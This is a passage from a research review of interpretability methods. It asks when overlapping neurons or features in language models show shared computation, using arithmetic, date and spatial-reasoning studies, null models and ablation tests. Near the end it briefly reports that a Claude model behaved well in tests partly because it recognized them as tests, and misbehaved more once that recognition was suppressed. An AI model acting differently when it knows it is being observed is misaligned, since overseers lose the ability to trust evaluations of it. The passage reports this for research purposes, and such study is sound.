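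The claim also requires similar behavior across languages. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy was between 0 and 4% for every problem type and language. The questions had four options, with the correct one equally often in each position, so a model that always chose the first would score about 25%. Scores this low suggest that the model rarely answered in the expected format or that the scoring went wrong. Llama's activations did contain spatial information, since a linear probe recovered relative positions from them about as well as from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But equally low scores in three languages are not evidence that the model can solve the problems in all three and computes the answers differently in each.

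Qwen provides a better test, and the SAE results that An and colleagues describe in detail come from this model. On calculating positions, its performance was reasonably similar in English (62%), Chinese (52.5%) and Arabic (57.5%). On relative positions, it scored 49% in English but only 31% in Arabic. On facing directions, it was close to chance in every language (26–28%). Different pathways are therefore plausible for at most some of Qwen's results. Testing for them would require ablating the features that matter in one language and checking whether performance in the others changes.

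### Arithmetic in four formats

The best case for overlap as a measurement is *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, by de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy across the models was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

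To find each format's circuit, the researchers paired every problem with a version that had plus and minus swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both and estimated how much each MLP neuron, at the last token of the prompt, contributed to the model's preference for one answer over the other. The top 1% of neurons formed the circuit. They used the model's answers instead of the correct ones so that the method could find the neurons the model relies on, even in a format where it is usually wrong.

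The average Jaccard similarity with the numeric circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. These scores are low in absolute terms but well above the 0.005 expected for two random sets that each contain 1% of the neurons. A similarity of 0.145 means that the circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, and 0.069 means that they share about 13%. The languages rank in the same order by accuracy.

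Overlap also helped predict which models did well. Across the 13 models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.75 in English (p = 0.003), 0.58 in Spanish (p = 0.04) and 0.47 in Italian (p = 0.10). The Italian correlation was not significant, but with so few models its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.81, so a relationship there can't be ruled out.

Correlations across models can come from other differences between them, such as size or general ability. In the experiments on copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that two circuit measures had a correlation of 0.96 when they pooled five models, but the correlation within each model averaged 0.01. The more convincing evidence from de Varda and colleagues therefore comes from comparing problems within a single model.

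### Predicting individual answers

For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the estimated contributions of the numeric circuit's neurons to get the "loading" on that circuit. They scaled the model's preference so that it is 0 on the version with the signs switched and 1 on the original. A loading of 0.3 roughly means that these neurons account for 30% of the preference.

Problems that a model solved tended to have higher loadings than those it got wrong. The correlation was positive and significant in 12 of 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Although the Italian and numeric circuits have few neurons in common (their similarity is 0.069), the numeric circuit still helps predict which Italian problems a model will solve.

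Low loading predicts failure better than high loading predicts success. Accuracy was close to zero when the numeric circuit contributed little. It rose as the circuit contributed more, but the outcome also became less certain. We would expect this if the circuit is usually necessary but not sufficient. For example, a model might use the circuit and still fail because it converted "novantasette" (97) to 87. Base rates also make failure easier to predict, since the median model failed 93% of the Italian problems.

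De Varda and colleagues checked the estimates by patching. They ran each model on the version of each problem with the signs switched, gave the numeric circuit's neurons their values from the original problem, and measured how much of the original preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, more of the preference tended to return on problems the model had solved. Patching random neurons predicted accuracy much less well. This shows that the output depends on the circuit in each language, but not that the neurons' values are interchangeable between formats, because both runs used the same language.

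In Llama-3.1-8B, they also compared loading with simpler predictors. Two were probes trained on problems written in digits to predict from the model's activations whether it would answer correctly. Another was answer entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness they attributed to loading and entropy.

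| Language | Loading on the numeric circuit | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in every language, and it needs no correct answers for training. But someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer would do better with entropy, especially in Spanish and Italian. Entropy is also easier to compute, since it doesn't require a second version of the problem or any gradients. Loading still added information that the other measures lacked, and it connects a likely failure to particular neurons.

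When de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that Llama's accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit from each format, not just the numeric one, predicted accuracy in all the others. They would expect this if the formats all draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. But they measured these neurons at the last token, so the neurons might only help to write an answer the model calculated earlier. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure whether two formats engage the same units, but cannot infer what those units compute.

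## Evidence that would justify a claim of shared computation

Each of the four meanings of "shared" needs its own evidence, as the table shows.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same unit is active in both tasks | In each task, the unit is more active than on a matched control, and the larger p-value is significant | The unit is just as active on one task's control |
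| The same information is present in both tasks | A decoder trained on one task works on the other, and works better than in a randomized model | Each task's own decoder works, but neither transfers |
| Both outputs depend on the unit | Ablating it impairs each task more than ablating similar units does, and the larger p-value is significant | The effect on one task is too small to matter, even after a check for backup components |
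| The unit performs the same operation in both tasks | Swapping an intermediate value between tasks gives the answer that this operation predicts and rival accounts do not | The answer matches a rival account |

Evidence for a weaker claim about a model does not justify a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If researchers can predict refusals from a layer's activations, they can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, they can claim that the change works on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism.

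Decoders need a randomized model as a baseline because the input may already contain the information they decode. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear classifiers could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer of BERT, an early language model. However, they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

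### Conjunction tests for ablation

The claim that both outputs depend on a unit is a conjunction, so the minimum statistic applies to the ablation effects as well as to activity. Suppose a feature is clearly active in both addition and translation, and ablating it lowers accuracy on addition with p = 0.0001 and on translation with p = 0.15. The conjunction p-value for activity may be tiny, but for the ablation effects it is 0.15, the larger of the two p-values, so there is little evidence that translation depends on the feature.

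The tests should also be one-tailed, because two-tailed tests could count effects with opposite signs as a conjunction. For example, the inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Medium helped in one task and slightly hurt in the other.

Two large effects in the same direction are not enough to establish the unit's role. Removing a fuse stops both a lamp and a radio, even though the fuse produces neither light nor sound.

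### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared in December 2025 and has since been through a revision, proposes treating explanations of neural networks as statistical estimates. A researcher first specifies which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation are admissible, and how to measure error. For a circuit, the question might be what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The paper distinguishes four ways to fail, each of which can occur in an overlap study:

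| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | Two tasks share a feature in one SAE but not after retraining |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | The shared features account for little of the behavior in either task |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | One shared mechanism and two separate ones predict the same results |
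| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | A researcher measures shared activity and reports shared computation |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error. Comparison with null models, which lack the mechanism in question, catches many mismatches. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

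Suppose two tasks have a Jaccard similarity of 0.40, and three of 20 randomized models score 0.40 or more. Then p = (3 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.19. The choice of null model depends on the question. Randomizing all the weights tests whether the result requires any learning, while randomizing one block tests whether it requires what that block learned.

Neither remedy helps if several explanations really do fit equally well. The paper therefore asks researchers to report the whole set of surviving explanations instead of picking one. Its full reporting procedure has six steps:

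1. Specify the behavior, the inputs, the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error.
2. Report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained.
3. Determine whether the evidence singles out one explanation.
4. Report how the result varies with seeds, datasets and analysis choices.
5. Compare the result with null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

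Exploratory work is exempt, so researchers can still use overlap freely to find hypotheses.

### From activity to organization

Hu and colleagues (November 2026) set out principles for getting from a measurement to a mechanism. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it, so an overlap study would need to repeat its analysis with another dictionary and another kind of ablation. They also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task information after excluding the neurons individually selective for it, so a study limited to those neurons would have missed part of the code.

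The next two principles distinguish information that is present from information the model uses, and a component's causal relevance from its causal role. To establish a role, researchers have to predict where an intervention will have an effect, what it will change, and what it will leave unchanged.

Even components with known roles can depend on each other in different ways. Hu and colleagues describe mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Activity in a motor area soon recovered after experimenters briefly silenced it on one side of the brain, but it did not recover before the delay ended if they silenced both sides. Apparently, each side could maintain the plan and restore the other. Two tasks in a language model could likewise use the same components but connect them differently. The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and models,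 and to revise the choice of unit if something else is more stable.

Both proposals are against reporting one quantity as evidence for another, and under either one, overlap alone would not justify a claim of shared computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for null models, error bars and a list of explanations not yet ruled out. A purely descriptive claim about overlap that had all of these would meet its standard. Hu and colleagues would still ask what the shared units do and how they fit together. They set no thresholds for how much evidence is enough, and the statistical proposal is more useful for deciding that.

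### A protocol for addition and dates

Suppose a researcher finds 40 neurons in the MLP of layer 20 that are active both on sums such as "17 + 18 =" and on questions such as "Nine days after 26 March is". The claim is that these neurons add the two numbers in both tasks. The researcher writes down three hypotheses before testing it:

- Shared addition: the neurons add 26 and 9 to get 35, and later layers turn "35 March" into 4 April.
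- Separate calculation: the model uses up the five days left in March and counts the other four into April. The number 35 never arises, and the neurons merely respond to numbers.
- Shared output: other components work out the answer, and the neurons only help to write it.

The sample has 600 problems of each kind that the model solves, with 200 for choosing the neurons and 400 for testing them. Every date problem runs past the end of a month, because otherwise the sum and the day in the answer would be the same number. Half of them begin in 30-day months and half in 31-day months. The sums cover the same range in both tasks.

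Each task also has 400 control prompts with similar numbers but nothing to add, such as "Of 17 and 18, the first is" and "A nine-day trip starts on 26 March. The start date is". A neuron counts as active in both tasks only if, in each task, it is more active on the problems than on the controls. Because 40 neurons are tested, the larger of its two p-values must be at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125.

The researcher then trains a linear decoder to read the sum from layer 20 on addition problems, and applies it unchanged to dates. For the March question, the decoder should read 35, not 4. But a linear decoder could do the addition itself if the model only represents 26 and 9 separately, without adding them. The decoder should therefore read the sum more accurately after the layer's MLP than before it, and more accurately than in a randomized model.

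For the ablation, the researcher replaces the neurons' activations with their averages on the control prompts, and compares the damage with that from 99 random sets of 40 equally active neurons. The results might look like this:

| Task | Drop on problems | Drop on controls | Difference | Random sets with as large a difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 59 points | 4 points | 55 points | 0 of 99 | 0.01 |
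| Dates | 22 points | 4 points | 18 points | 2 of 99 | 0.03 |

The conjunction p-value is 0.03. If the researcher set 10 points beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter, the effect on dates is also large enough, since its 95% interval is about 13.5 to 22.5 points.

This result is compatible with both shared addition and shared output. To distinguish them, the researcher copies the 40 neurons' activations from one task into the other:

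| Hypothesis | From "17 + 18 =" into "Two days after 11 April is" | From "Nine days after 26 March is" into "2 + 11 =" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared addition | 5 May | 35 |
| Shared output | 35 | 4 |
| Separate calculation | No consistent change from 13 April | No consistent change from 13 |

Neither prompt alone leads to "5 May". The model would have to take the 35 from the sum and convert it using the length of April.

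A successful swap could still mean that the neurons pass on a sum calculated earlier, so the researcher also changes the neurons' input. Just before the 18 in "17 + 18 =" reaches the neurons, the researcher replaces it with the nine from the date question. If the neurons do the addition, the answer should become 26 when their values can change, and stay at 35 when the researcher holds them at their original values.

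An even finer test would target the carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes two-digit addition as an algorithm with a separate variable for the carry, and tests this description by swapping that variable. If the model uses the same algorithm for dates, copying only the carry from "17 + 18 =" into the April question should change the answer from 13 April to 23 April.

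Before testing swaps between tasks, the researcher must check that swaps work within each task. Copying from "17 + 18 =" into "2 + 11 =" should give 35, and copying from the March question into the April question should give 5 May. Suppose the swaps within each task usually work. If swaps between tasks then give the predicted answers no more often than swaps of random neurons, that refutes the claim that the neurons do interchangeable work. If the swap from dates to sums consistently gives 4, that refutes the claim of shared addition. A nonsignificant result in a small sample would not refute either claim.

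### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested a similar claim on Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents months as points around a circle, so it could plausibly have answered by rotating from August to February. The rival hypothesis was that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

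The swaps favored addition over rotation. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into a sum, the model answered with the predicted total, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high). It never answered with a month. Totals that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, gave different answers, which would not be expected if the model used rotation. When the researchers copied a 14 from a sum into a month question, the model tended to answer February.

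They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that matter for all four tasks. The table shows accuracy for additions within one cycle, such as up to 12 months.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons ablated | All other MLP neurons in the layer ablated | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

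Removing these 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the other 99.8% of the layer's MLP. The statistical evidence is weakest for weekdays, where correct answers fell from 45 of 49 to 20 of 49. Even that drop gives a z of about 5, so the four effects easily pass a conjunction test.

Together with the swaps, this is strong evidence of shared addition, at least for months and hours. The evidence for weekdays is less clear because the swaps fit the predictions only if Monday counted as 5, a numbering that Feucht and colleagues adopted after seeing the results and could not explain. They studied one model and did not work out how it converts a total into a month.

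### The cost of causal tests

The ablation test in the date protocol ablates 100 sets of neurons on each of 1,600 prompts, which takes 160,000 short runs. Testing 10,000 neurons one at a time on the same prompts would take 16 million runs. Overlap is therefore useful for choosing which neurons to test, although it can miss some that matter.

Null models need not add much computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 null models are enough to reach p < 0.05, and that some, such as a random rotation of one layer's activations, require a single run or less. Long outputs are a harder problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, reports that computations that unfold over many generated tokens remain difficult to identify. A protocol that works for a one-word date may therefore not be feasible for a page of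 reasoning.

### Backup components

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair, which is how much later components compensate for an ablated attention head. They compared what the head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes.

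Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already oppose key neurons in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to damage. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually weakened the signal from one or two key neurons. The effects of most later components changed linearly, with no sudden jump. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed the key neurons in proportion to their signal and 16 reinforced them. On this account, ablating a key neuron removes the signal that the compensating components were already opposing.

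Ablation can make a feature that two tasks share look specific to one of them if a later component cancels more of its effect in the other. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the correct answer's logit in both tasks, and a later component cancels 90% of that in task A but only 10% in task B. Ablating the feature lowers the logit by 0.4 in A and 3.6 in B. A researcher might conclude that only B uses the feature, even though it adds 4 to the logit in both.

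Holding later components at their original values would reveal the feature's contribution of 4. Varying the strength of the intervention also helps. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale on which 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes the difference between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 reverses it. Setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a different strength on this scale for each prompt. Comparing two tasks at equal strengths would avoid mistaking a stronger intervention in one for a greater dependence on the feature.

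### Several explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations each. Preferring the simplest still left more than one. Networks trained on several tasks had fewer explanations, though the decline leveled off after four tasks.

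*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example of this problem, which it calls overdetermination. Components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone reproduces the behavior. In an overlap study, a search might select A for one task and B for another and report no overlap, although the model uses both in both tasks. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which an explanation that includes only B cannot predict. The same test on B rules out an explanation that includes only A.

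In larger models, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. But a claim of shared computation doesn't require a unique explanation of the whole model. If the same neurons compute both 26 + 9 and 17 + 18 in every remaining explanation, the claim is justified, even if the explanations differ on how those neurons add.

### Prediction and control

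Some researchers doubt that such detailed explanations are worth pursuing. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by measurable tasks that track a practical goal. One of its examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognized that they were tests. Researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, without needing to know in detail how the model recognized tests. The rate of misaligned behavior then rose to about 8%.

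That purpose did not require a claim of shared computation. Useful results still need controls, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it lacks a null model or error bars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers may confirm that a mechanism causes a behavior and still be unable to control that behavior reliably.

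The pragmatic view allows claims about mechanisms, since Google DeepMind counts predicting the outcome of an intervention as a suitable task. In the date example, a researcher could retrain only the 40 neurons on sums the model gets wrong, and predict that the model will also improve on dates with the same totals but not on other questions about dates. If the model had a separate mechanism for dates, the researcher would have no reason to expect that improvement.
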